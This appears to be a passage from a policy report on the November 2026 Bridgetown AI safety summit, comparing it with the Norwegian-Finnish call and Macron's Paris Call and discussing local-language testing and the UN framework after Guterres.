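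Barbados has little bargaining power on its own, because a company could refuse its terms and lose few customers. The Caribbean Community, CARICOM, has agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional AI policy, and a condition that all its members imposed would be harder to ignore. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar argument in a video message to the summit, saying that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to get access to markets. A threat to deny access is more credible from France, especially if the rest of the EU joins.

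### Testing in local languages

The UN scientific panel, whose experts the General Assembly appoints, published a brief on capacity-building the day before the summit. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fall short or are unsafe. Guterres added that countries should test whether the systems work safely in local conditions.

In a basic test of this kind, speakers of a language write ordinary questions and dangerous requests, and put both to a model in that language and in English. They then compare the two languages on how often the model answers the questions correctly and how often it refuses the requests. Judging the answers is the difficult part, because a wrong dose or a veiled threat may look harmless to someone with a poor grasp of the language.

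Smaller countries can contribute this kind of testing without being rich. A developer in California can hire translators, but people in Barbados or Haiti will usually know better what a patient or a voter there would type. Their results would give a shared risk assessment evidence that is hard to get elsewhere. They would still need access to the models, and developers would have to be willing to fix the problems testers found.

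### What was new in Bridgetown

This report counts a smaller country as influential only if it has changed a text, a rule or an agenda. Most of the points raised in Bridgetown had been made before.

| Point | Who raised it in Bridgetown | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing of frontier models | Guterres | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Common methods of testing | Guterres | Guterres in Geneva, July 2026 |
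| Learning from serious incidents | Guterres | Norwegian and Finnish call, September 2026 |
| Testing in local languages | Guterres, citing the UN panel's brief | Network of safety institutes, 2025 |
| Regional computing pools | Participants, according to Mottley | Affordable computing in the New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| Payment for damage by AI agents | Mottley, answering a question | Responsibility in general terms, Guterres in Geneva, July 2026 |
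| A buyer's right to cut off a model | Mottley, answering a question | Not in the Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi declarations |

In the Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, governments had already given developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Guterres told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that safety "travels with the technology" when countries align on how to test systems and assign responsibility. He could therefore have made most of his Bridgetown proposals without prompting from Barbados.

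The kill switch is the best candidate for a new idea, though the questioner suggested it and Mottley agreed. Lawyers and legislators have argued about liability for years, but Mottley's version is unusually concrete because it starts from a victim in a country with no AI industry. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI. This was close to Mottley's position on liability, but also to his own in July. By early December, there was no sign that another government had adopted the kill switch.

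There is somewhat better evidence that the Norwegian and Finnish call influenced the summit. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it. She was hardly a neutral judge, but her claim fits Mottley's account, in which participants asked for support for an international initiative on human control of frontier models. The call's demand for an institution was less successful, since Guterres proposed a framework and nobody has decided who would run it.

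Barbados's clearest achievement was getting the meeting held and helping to choose its subjects. The summit was mainly about safety, but one roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. In New Delhi, India had made access the main subject and left safety out of the declaration. Mottley argued in Bridgetown that access and safety belong together, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Because there was no negotiated text, it is unclear whether a large group of governments would have kept the language on danger. But the summit did show that a small developing country can host a summit on safety if the UN shares the work and the meeting lasts one day.

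### The Paris Call

Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gained supporters faster than the Norwegian and Finnish text. Six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). By 20 November, 17 states and ten developers had signed. Three days later, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. If two leaders of the same country signed, as happened with Finland in September, the number of states would be slightly lower than 18.

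| | Norwegian and Finnish call | Paris Call | Bridgetown summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Led by | Two smaller countries | France | Barbados and the UN |
| Support from governments | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | 18 heads of state and government by 23 November | No signatures reported |
| Companies | Addressed, but not signatories | 11 AI leaders signed | Took part; urged to invest |
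| Testing | Mandatory in companies' own protocols, with independent evaluation | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Common approaches, in a future framework |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Shared alerts | More openness, including about near misses |

The main advantage of the Paris Call is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, so the companies that would have to do the testing have made a public promise. Its main weakness is that the phrase "where appropriate" lets them decide when outside testing is needed. It also has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta was among the first signatories. The Norwegian and Finnish demand is stricter, but companies have no obligation to meet it.

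The Paris Call includes outside testing and shared information about incidents, two of the things Norway and Finland had asked for seven weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with their having influenced it, but this is weak evidence. California already required developers to report safety incidents, and France may have taken both ideas from there or from the companies.

### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, a little over five weeks into the year that he gave governments to develop the framework. The scientific panel and the UN Dialogue do not depend on him, because the General Assembly created both. The framework and the $3 billion fund are less secure, because they are his proposals and the Call to Action does not oblige any government to pursue them. His successor may adopt them, rename them or let them lapse, and may also replace Gill, who has explained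 the framework to the press.

The next Secretary-General will also have to deal with governments that do not need the UN to discuss AI. In its report on Guterres's last address to the General Assembly, CNA (2026) wrote that he had tried for ten years to make the UN a forum for governing new technologies while major powers increasingly bypassed it. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI, and Japan wants to host its own AI summit that year. If the G20 writes the standards first, most smaller countries will again be given a text they did not help write.

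The UN Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May is the earliest scheduled meeting where every government could take up the framework. Its co-chairs already have to consult governments on "common understandings", which could include common terms and methods for testing. One co-chair, Mutryce Agatha Williams, represents Saint Kitts and Nevis, which, like Barbados, belongs to CARICOM. She has about four months from the start of the year to find out whether governments that welcomed the idea in Bridgetown will accept any wording for it.
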